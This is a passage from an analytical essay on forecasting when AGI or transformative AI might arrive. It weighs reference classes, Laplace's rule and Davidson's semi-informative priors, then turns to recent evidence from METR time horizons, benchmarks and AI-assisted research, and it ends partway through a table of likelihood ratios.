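Some of the famous failures are doubtful as well. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with the intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so, and the article contains several errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but he added that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. Muehlhauser concluded that there was a period of great optimism from 1956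 to about 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

Surveys are less likely than collections of quotations to over-represent the boldest forecasters. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. The earliest known survey of experts, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Most therefore did not expect it soon, but the 59% who expected it by 2022 were still too early.

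Forecasters have recently erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence reports that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people he knew who bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important. He thought it was a bad bet at the time, but now says it worked out better than he could have imagined. He is writing about people who turned out to be right, so his examples are as hand-picked as the failed predictions quoted from the 1960s. A forecaster might respond to these surprises by moving her dates earlier, because progress has beaten expectations, or by trusting detailed forecasts less, because so many of them were wrong.

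### Accelerations of economic growth

Transformative AI is by definition a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so one natural reference class is earlier changes on that scale. The economist Robin Hanson tried to identify them in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He found that a model with three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit estimates of world output over two million years well. The last row of the table shows what would follow from another speed-up of similar size.

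| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| A hypothetical next mode | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

World output rose by a factor of a few hundred in each growth mode before the next one replaced it. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new mode might begin within the next century.

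Both sides of the AI debate use this history. People who expect rapid change point out that steady growth of 2% or 3% a year is recent and that the growth rate has changed by enormous factors before. Sceptics point out that such a change has happened only twice since people began to farm.

Estimates based on the same two accelerations in economic growth can differ widely because they measure time differently. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and two accelerations in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years. At a constant annual hazard, that gives a 0.4% chance of another in the next 25 years. Counting from the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago, reduces the chance to 0.02%. But if the economy has to grow by a certain factor before it changes mode, time should be measured in doublings of output. If that factor is a few hundred, or about eight doublings, we might assume that each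 doubling carries a 1 in 8 chance of an acceleration. At 3% growth, 25 years contain slightly more than one doubling, so the chance is about 13%.

These rough calculations are not serious forecasts, but they show that the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's theory of growth. Counting in doublings makes sense if a larger economy makes the next breakthrough more likely, for instance by supporting more inventors, and counting in years does if the two accelerations were accidents unrelated to the size of the economy.

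Davidson examined such a theory in another 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. For most of history, more output could feed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output, so growth sped up. Over the last century and a half, families have had fewer children as they have grown richer, which ended this feedback loop. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, more output could pay for more AI systems and the loop would start again.

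Davidson compared three interpretations of the history of economic growth. The first is that growth has been steady for more than a century and will stay steady or slow down. The second is that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years and will do so again. The third is that the long-run data are too poor, and our understanding of what drove growth too limited, to justify confidence in either of the first two. He concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain.

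The weakest part of the argument from growth is the data. It covers only two transitions, and the figures for output before modern times are reconstructions. The model's industrial mode doubles output every 6.3 years, which would mean growth of more than 11% a year, a rate the world economy has never come close to sustaining.

Armstrong and Sotala suggested another test: imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the model would still hold. If the industrial revolution depended on some accident of European religion or politics, a model that treats its timing as regular can be right only if the accident was either inevitable or unnecessary. Armstrong worked through a series of such cases and judged that Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible views about how technology and society develop. By contrast, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors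 on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

Even a reliable rate of growth accelerations wouldn't be a base rate for the arrival of transformative AI, because something other than AI could cause the next acceleration, and AGI could arrive years before growth changed. This class is most relevant to definitions of transformative AI that mention growth or the pace of technology.

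### How earlier technologies spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process by which organisations change to use those products well. They argue that the economic impact comes mainly from this last stage, so they expect AI to transform society over decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

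Electric motors illustrate why the last stage takes so long. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. They took about two more decades to reach half. Factories had been built around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work, which required new buildings, new skills and new managers.

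*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This class has far more cases than the class of growth accelerations. But the paper also finds that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, so the average probably overstates the delay for a technology invented now. The average also includes many countries that adopted late, while the effects that matter most for AI timelines could begin in one or two leading countries.

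A more serious objection is that a delay in adoption doesn't delay the invention. Electric motors worked well long before most factories used them. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 can accept this history without changing her date. Whether the delay affects a forecast of *transformative* AI depends on what counts as transformative. Of Ord's examples, AI that could take over from humanity depends on capability, whereas mass unemployment would also require widespread adoption. The record of earlier technologies is therefore a reason to forecast a later date for mass unemployment, but it has little bearing on when AI could take over.

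People who expect fast change also doubt that electricity is a good comparison for AI. A sufficiently capable AI system might do much of the work of reorganising a factory itself, which an electric motor couldn't do. AI also doesn't have to spread through the whole economy to speed up AI research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company uses its systems for its own research first, and progress accelerates before most firms have adapted.

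Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that hospitals, courts and regulators limit the speed of change for reasons that better software doesn't remove. A hospital needs evidence that a system is safe with its own patients, which takes time to collect. This argument is strong for medicine but weaker for a software company that uses AI internally. The historical delay is therefore a better guide to some industries than to others, and an economy-wide average doesn't show the difference.

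### The dispute over whether any class will do

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there is no reference class for human extinction caused by AI. They say that how well past cases guide a forecast is a matter of degree. The same process produces every coin toss, so past tosses are an excellent guide. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast, but Tetlock has pointed out that forecasters could compare a Greek exit from the euro, which would have been the first of its kind, with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. They don't think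 that the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They are writing about the risk of human extinction, which no technology has caused. The date at which AI reaches some level of ability is a less extreme case, because people have built many technologies. But part of their argument still applies, since forecasting that date includes forecasting whether anyone can build such a system. Their use of electricity as an example is consistent with this, because they accept that past breakthroughs can give qualitative insight, and object to turning it into a number that governments then rely on.

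If no reference class is usable, critics can't accuse a forecaster with short timelines of neglecting the base rate. But the critics' own low probabilities aren't supported by a base rate either, so neither side can treat its forecast as the default.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, complained about how people used the outside view in arguments. He accepted that it works for questions such as when students will finish their work. Students predict this better from how long earlier assignments took than from imagining the steps of the new one, because the same causes are at work each time. He denied that this success extends to events with very different causes, such as advanced AI. One person puts advanced AI in a class with farming and industry, and another puts it in a class with failed prophecies of a new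 age. Each calls the result the outside view and treats any discussion of details as a lapse in discipline. Critics call this exchange "reference class tennis".

It is fair to object that transformative AI differs from past cases, but a forecaster who rejects every comparison with the past can't use past evidence to correct her forecast. Participants in the study of project costs gave the same reason for ignoring the record as AI forecasters do, that their case was different, and they were usually wrong. It would help if forecasters gave a reason for their choice of class that critics could examine. For example, someone who prefers to count growth in doublings can explain how a larger economy produces more inventions, and a critic can dispute that explanation.

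The term “outside view” causes some of the trouble. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using it. He listed things people called an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Like Beck, he objected that the name gives these practices a credibility that only counting past cases has earned. He wanted people to name the method they were using so that others could judge it on its merits.

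His advice is useful in the AI debate because these methods can produce opposite forecasts. Kurzweil grouped AI with computing technologies that had improved exponentially and concluded that it would arrive early, which Armstrong and Sotala classify as an outside view. Someone who groups AI forecasts with earlier ones that failed, and so predicts a late date, can also call that an outside view.

In a discussion with Kokotajlo about the proposal, the researcher Ben Garfinkel defended the term and the use of loose reference classes. He thought Tetlock's research should make people more suspicious of their own long chains of reasoning and somewhat more willing to consult reference classes, even ones quite unlike those that good forecasters used in Tetlock's studies.

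Garfinkel's example was an argument for short timelines that he had often heard. According to this argument, AI systems recently reached about the intelligence of an insect, around the time computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain. Human-level intelligence should then arrive around the time computers match the human brain, which might be soon. Garfinkel noted that clever people had formed this impression before. The roboticist Hans Moravec called the machines of his day insect-like in his book *Mind Children*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. In the 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks ran a research programme intended to progress from insect-like robots to human-like ones.

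Three cases are too few for a base rate, and Garfinkel conceded that Bostrom's remark might have been a quip. But they show how easily people see insect-level intelligence when they expect to, especially without a clear test of what an insect can do. A forecaster who knows about these cases should assign the impression a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Garfinkel added that the comparison weakens as researchers define the claim precisely and test it, because a careful measurement is a different kind of case from a loose impression. He also mentioned the slow reaction to Covid-19 as a possible example of people overweighting what they took to be the outside view.

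## Setting a prior for something that has never happened

A forecaster who can't find a satisfactory reference class for AGI still needs a number to start from. The most obvious record to use is that of AI research itself. The field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and in the 70 years since then it has had zero successes, at least by the more demanding definitions of AGI.

An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero, because many different probabilities could have produced the same record. If the chance of building AGI had been 1% every year, the chance of 70 years without it would have been 49%. At 0.1% a year it would have been 93%, and at 5% a year only 3%. So the record is good evidence against a high constant chance, but very little evidence for 0.1% a year over 1%. Yet AGI is almost ten times as likely in the next decade at 1% a year as at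 0.1%.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow by treating each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, *p*. He represented complete ignorance by starting with every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely, then updated by Bayes' rule after each trial.

To apply this to AGI, count each year as a trial. If the annual chance is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value of *p* gets a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of success in the next trial is the average of *p* under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

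**∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)**

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research institute that studies trends in AI, explains this more simply by imagining that the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real record began. With 70 real failures added, the total is one success in 72 trials, or a 1.4% chance of success next year.

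To find the chance that AGI does not arrive in the next ten years, we multiply the chances of failure in each year, which are 71/72, 72/73 and so on up to 80/81. Most terms cancel, leaving 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

Laplace's rule gives absurd forecasts for the early years. With no failures to count, someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Davidson points out that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, which people already knew in 1956. Laplace's rule leaves that knowledge out, so only the failures since 1956 count against AGI arriving next year. Correcting the early forecasts would also lower today's 12%.

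The early forecasts depend on the unit of time as well. If a trial is a month, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99%, and if it is two years, the chance falls to 83%. After 70 years without AGI, the unit hardly matters, since monthly trials give 12.5% for the next decade.

People use a version of Laplace's rule when they guess that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives an even chance that it will take more than another 71. Davidson's counterexample is a month-old building, which is unlikely to be demolished next month because most buildings last much longer.

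### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but drops the assumption of complete ignorance. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual reports on how much effort was going into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He asks what that person should believe, and calls the answer a semi-informative prior. It depends on four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success that she would have given the first trial.
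- The number of virtual successes determines how strongly she holds that opinion. The more there are, the less each failure changes her mind.
- The start date determines when she begins to count failures.
- The definition of a trial might be a calendar year or a certain amount of research or computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is

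**1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)**

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI at some point in the next *m* trials is

**m ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)**

Davidson's central inputs for the calendar-year version are a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. After 70 years of failure, the chance in the next ten years is 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 10 − 1), which is 10/379 or about 2.6%. Davidson himself calculated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, starting from the end of 2020. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, that was 16/379, or 4.2%. (Epoch AI's explainer mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability that high would make the chance over the next ten years almost 10%.)

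The table applies the formula to other first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance in the next 10 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.3% |

The formula shows that a long record of failed research is, by itself, only weak evidence that AGI is far off. For someone who began at 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/370. For someone who began at 1/1,000, they make almost no difference, because she expected them. The failures mostly lower the forecasts of people who were very optimistic in 1956. To arrive at a very low forecast today, a person would need to have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take many centuries.

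The number of virtual successes is harder to grasp, so Davidson recommends choosing it by looking at the updates it produces. Suppose someone gives AGI a 1/100 chance in the first year and then sees 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, her annual chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which seems too large a drop, since 50 failures are not very surprising if the chance is 1 in 100. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105, which would make sense if she had already been very sure how hard AGI would be. Davidson prefers a number between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 in the calendar-year example lowers the ten-year chance from 2.6% to about 2.2%.

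The start date matters less than one might expect. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's forecast for 2036 is 4.8% if the count begins in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, and 2.3% if it begins in 1650, when philosophers were trying to represent rational thought in symbols. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, lowers the forecast to 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson gave early years less weight, in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast was about 3%.

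### Using research goals to bound the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability has by far the largest effect on the result, and there is no direct evidence about it. Davidson therefore uses reference classes to suggest bounds or estimates for it.

The reference class Davidson finds most informative is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 major advances in areas such as medicine, transport and energy, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of 1/76, and so a 6.5% chance of AGI in the next ten years. But the list leaves out goals that scientists have pursued for decades without success, such as a fusion power plant. To allow for this, Davidson sets his conservative estimate at 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success within 100 years. His optimistic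 estimate is 1/50. He argues that going below 1/3,000 is hard to justify, because it would mean being about 97% sure that a serious field will fail to reach one of its central aims in a century.

Another reference class sets an upper bound on the first-trial probability. If a high value applies to AGI, it should also apply to similar technologies that scientists are trying to build. Davidson supposes that scientists were trying to build ten potentially transformative technologies in 2020, and that we should expect fewer than 0.5 successes among them in a decade. This suggests a first-trial probability below 1/100, though he puts little trust in the exact figure.

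He gets a similar bound from past technologies that transformed work and society. These are rare, and AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind. If there have been two so far, and the chance of another depends on how much technological progress happens in a year, the first-trial probability should be below 1/130.

Notable unsolved conjectures in mathematics are the reference class with the best data, but they are also the least relevant. AI Impacts found that such a conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Davidson doubts that proving a theorem has much in common with building AGI.

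He combined these figures informally into a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, "perhaps higher". He describes all the arguments as fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He chose the four classes because he could get a number out of them, not because they were the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from an invention's conception to its completion, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Both would probably have lowered the estimate.

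Much of the argument depends on the word "feasible" in the first class. People will accept the record of successful research fields as a guide if they think AGI resembles a vaccine, but not if they think it resembles immortality. Davidson can point out that most experts regard AGI as possible in principle and that the human brain shows general intelligence can exist, but neither point shows that AGI is feasible within a century.

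### Counting research and computing power instead of years

The calendar-year version treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI.

He used percentage increases in researcher-years to avoid making the forecast too precise. If every researcher-year had the same chance of producing AGI and the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, most of the probability would fall within a period of about 20 years. That is far too narrow for someone who doesn't know whether AGI will take a thousand researcher-years or a hundred million. With percentage increases, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 has the same chance of producing AGI as going from a million to two million. This also fits a common economic model of research, in which a given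 percentage increase in total effort always improves the technology by the same percentage.

To set the first-trial probability for this version, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year forecast is right for a field that grows at an ordinary rate. He took the ordinary rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in an ordinary field.

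Both the past and the future therefore contain more trials. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 become about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The formula gives 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4.2% for calendar years. With the same growth rates, the chance for the ten years from 2026 rises from 2.6% to about 5%.

Fast growth in inputs raises the near-term probability because more attempts will be made in the coming years. But the forecast doesn't rise in proportion, because earlier growth also added to the number of past failures. If growth has always been steady, the chance for the next ten years can't exceed 12.5%, however fast that growth is. A higher chance requires inputs to grow faster than they did before.

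Davidson notes that spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, while computing kept getting cheaper. In his third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system. The largest run by 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and considered two possible costs for the largest run by then, $100 million and $100 billion. That run would use about 2,000 or 2 million times as much computing power as GPT-3's.

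Davidson also had to decide how many doublings of computing power one doubling of research is worth. An OpenAI study had found that better methods cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition task by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research on AI roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower spending and 13% with the higher.

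His central estimate for this version is higher still, at 15%, because he also considered how much computing brains and evolution have used. In one calculation, he assumed that AGI needs at least 10²¹ operations, roughly what it would take to run a program as demanding as a human brain for two weeks. He gave it an 80% chance of needing no more than 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Spreading the 80% evenly gives each tenfold increase a 4% chance. GPT-3 had already covered almost three of the 20 tenfold increases without producing AGI, which raises the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5%. The lower spending adds 3.3 tenfold increases by 2036, for a 15% chance, and the higher adds 6.3, for 28%. Davidson calls these biological comparisons highly speculative and says they depart from the spirit of his project.

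The table shows his forecasts for 2036 under each definition of a trial. The low column combines pessimistic first-trial probabilities with slow growth in inputs, and the high column combines optimistic ones with fast growth.

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
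| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### The 2021 results and how to update them

For his overall forecast, Davidson gave 30% initial weight to each definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. Because AGI had not been built by 2020, he then reduced the weight on versions that had made early AGI more likely. His central forecast in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low forecast of 1% and a high forecast of 18%. His central forecast for 2100 was 20%, and Epoch AI gives about 11% by 2050 for the same distribution.

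A more optimistic starting point can lead to a lower forecast after the adjustment for past failures. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Under that rule, AGI would almost certainly have arrived by now if it were possible, so 70 failures raise her probability that it is impossible to about 95%, and her chance for the next ten years drops to 0.7%. If she uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 instead, her probability that it is impossible rises only to 24%, and her ten-year chance is 2%.

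Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high, because his imaginary forecaster didn't know how far the systems of 2020 were from AGI. The simplest correction is to rule out the years in which AGI clearly wasn't going to arrive. He calculated that if there was no AGI by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. By his definition, 2025 did pass without AGI, so 4.6% is a better figure to use now than 8%. (Anyone who agrees with the *Nature* article that frontier AI already counts as AGI has no use for either.)

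Moving the date is only a partial update, because the 4.6% still relies on Davidson's forecasts of research and spending from about 2020. In his central case, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2036. A forecaster should replace such assumptions with what has happened since, but faster growth doesn't automatically raise the probability, because past growth adds to the count of failed trials and only future growth adds new chances of success.

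### Whether the trials mean anything

A model in which every attempt has the same chance of success from the beginning looks wrong for most inventions, including AGI. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so it seems odd to give that year a 1 in 300 chance. Ancient Greek inventors couldn't have made an electric light bulb even if they had tried for centuries, and the chance of success grew only as people learned about electricity and materials.

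Davidson accepts that AI research isn't really a series of identical trials, but replies that his probabilities describe a person's beliefs, and that the person can skip the trials and directly state how much effort they think AGI will take. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance that AGI takes more than 299 years of effort, with a long tail in case it is much harder. Someone can find that reasonable without believing that AGI had a real chance of arriving in 1957. This answers the complaint that a "first trial" is meaningless, but the model still can't represent some sensible opinions, such as the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 and is unlikely before or after.

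AGI might also require several separate breakthroughs. Davidson modeled this by giving each breakthrough its own prior and requiring all of them. With two breakthroughs, his forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%. He kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%, since he had already allowed for AGI's difficulty when he chose that figure. Requiring several breakthroughs makes AGI less likely in the early years of that period, so more of the 25% falls in later years, including those just ahead.

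The result is very different if the forecaster claims to know that several independent breakthroughs are still missing. Under Laplace's rule, one missing breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036, but three have a 0.8% chance of all arriving. This calculation treats the chance of solving each problem as unaffected by success with the others, which is a strong assumption if the same methods keep solving different problems. It also uses information about the state of AI research, which Davidson deliberately excluded from the prior.

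A more damaging criticism is that the results mostly reflect the inputs. Davidson agrees, arguing that using another mathematical model with the same inputs would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, whereas varying the first-trial probability among values he considers defensible moves the calendar-year forecast from 0.5% to 12%. The inputs may also not be sensitive enough to the definition of AGI. A slightly easier or harder milestone could get the same first-trial probability, because nobody can judge "ambitious technologies" that precisely. The method also has no track record. Davidson suggested testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the 20th century, but he left that for future research.

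The method can therefore provide a starting range, with reasons that people can dispute one at a time, rather than a measured base rate of 8%. Someone who starts at 0.01% for the next ten years has to explain why a serious research field should be expected to take tens of thousands of years, and someone who starts at 50% has to explain why the last 70 years without success didn't surprise her. Most defensible inputs give a chance of about 1% to 10% for the next decade, before considering what current AI systems can do.

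A prior in that range also shows how strong the evidence for a higher forecast must be. Davidson's 4.6%, spread evenly over the years to 2036, is about a 2% chance in five years. To move from 2% to the roughly 20% that Ord gives transformative AI, a forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12. The comparison is rough because Davidson and Ord define their milestones differently.

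## How far evidence about AI should move the prior

Someone who starts from Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and ends at 50% has moved from odds of 8:92 to even odds, which requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 92/8, or 11.5. If she starts from 4.6%, the figure that allows for 2025 passing without AGI, she needs a ratio of about 21.

A likelihood ratio of 11.5 requires evidence that had at most an 8.7% chance of appearing if AGI does *not* arrive by 2036, since the evidence can't be more than 100% probable if AGI does arrive by then. Many impressive results don't meet this requirement, because they would also be fairly likely if transformative AI were still decades away.

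Some evidence shows that AGI is feasible without showing when it will come. Davidson's distribution puts 8% on AGI by 2036 and 20% on AGI by 2100. If a forecaster who starts from this distribution becomes certain that AGI will arrive this century but learns nothing about when, her probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 8/20, or 40%. To go higher, she needs evidence that favours earlier dates over later ones, and the AI systems of 2026 might look much the same whether AGI is nine or fifteen years away.

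She also has to account for overlap in her evidence. Two pieces with a likelihood ratio of 4 each raise a probability of 8% to 58% if they are independent, but only to 26% if the second repeats the first. If they partly overlap, she should estimate the second ratio as if she already knew the first piece. If that lowers it from 4 to 2, the probability rises to 41%.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

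A common reaction to forecasts of transformative AI this century is that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that he had this reaction too, and tries to work out what could justify it. He was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which produced Davidson's report. He thinks "too wild" usually means that a claim looks very unlikely when viewed in some simple way. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google has to explain what sets it apart from all the start-ups whose founders thought the same. The simple view supplies a prior, and the further the claim is from that prior, the stronger the evidence it needs.

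Karnofsky was forecasting AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The table compares his probabilities with Davidson's and gives the likelihood ratio needed to get from one to the other.

| AI arrives by | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 |
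| 2100 | 20% | about 67% | 8 |

Karnofsky concludes that there is no enormous burden of proof, and the ratios support that conclusion. Two independent positive results, each with a ratio of 4, on the medical test described earlier would be stronger evidence than he needs for any of these dates. But this depends on Davidson's prior. Someone who starts at 1% for 2036 needs a ratio of 11 just to reach 10%.

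Another of Karnofsky's claims, that there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, needs much stronger evidence. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century is unusual. For instance, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people began working on AI less than a century ago. He suggests a prior of about 1 in 1,000 and accepts that this still leaves a burden of proof. Raising that prior to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176. A forecaster can therefore accept his dates for AI without accepting his claim about the century.

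Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would always reject the claim that we live in the most important century, since some people presumably will live in it and the rule would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a good argument against letting a low prior rule out the claim regardless of the evidence. It's a weaker argument against the low prior itself, because people living in that century could still change their minds when they saw strong evidence.

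He took the argument from steady economic growth more seriously, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. So his essay gives better support for taking AGI around the middle of the century seriously than for expecting it in the next few years. Anyone who expects it that soon has to rely mainly on what AI systems have done since he wrote.

### What current systems can do

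METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a system fails at it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.) In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In the January data, the figure doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024.

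Even if transformative AI were still decades away, a few years of fast progress wouldn't be very surprising, because the progress has mostly been on software tasks with results that a computer can check, which makes them easier to train for. But few people who expected AGI after 2100 would have predicted in 2021 that systems would be doing day-long programming tasks by 2026. The evidence favours earlier dates, though people can reasonably disagree about how strongly.

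Benchmark scores have risen even faster. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve, the best score was about 0.5% at its release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gives Astra 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features OpenAI designed. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

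A saturated benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and transformative AI didn't follow. Researchers usually design benchmarks to be slightly too hard for current systems, and developers then try to pass them, so some benchmarks will be saturated whenever AI is improving at all. The speed of improvement is more informative. On some benchmarks designed to be hard for AI, systems went from failing almost completely to near-perfect scores in about a year.

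The evidence that AI is doing AI research comes mostly from AI companies. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made these ratings. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, under human direction.

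An independent test had less favorable results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. We would expect this if AI systems were much better at carrying out research than at judging what counts as a good answer, though two cases are too few to establish that they are. Such systems could exist decades before AGI.

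The next table assigns invented percentages to these judgments to show the arithmetic. The two readers agree about how likely the evidence would be if AGI arrives by 2036, and disagree only about how likely it would be if AGI does not arrive by then.

| Evidence | Chance if AGI arrives by 2036 | Chance if not (sceptical reader) | Chance if not (receptive reader) | Likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
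| Longer tasks | 80% | 40% | 20% | 2 and 4 |
| Saturated benchmarks | 90% | 60% | 30% | 1.5 and 3 |
| AI used in AI research | 60% | 40% | 15% | 1.5 and 4 |

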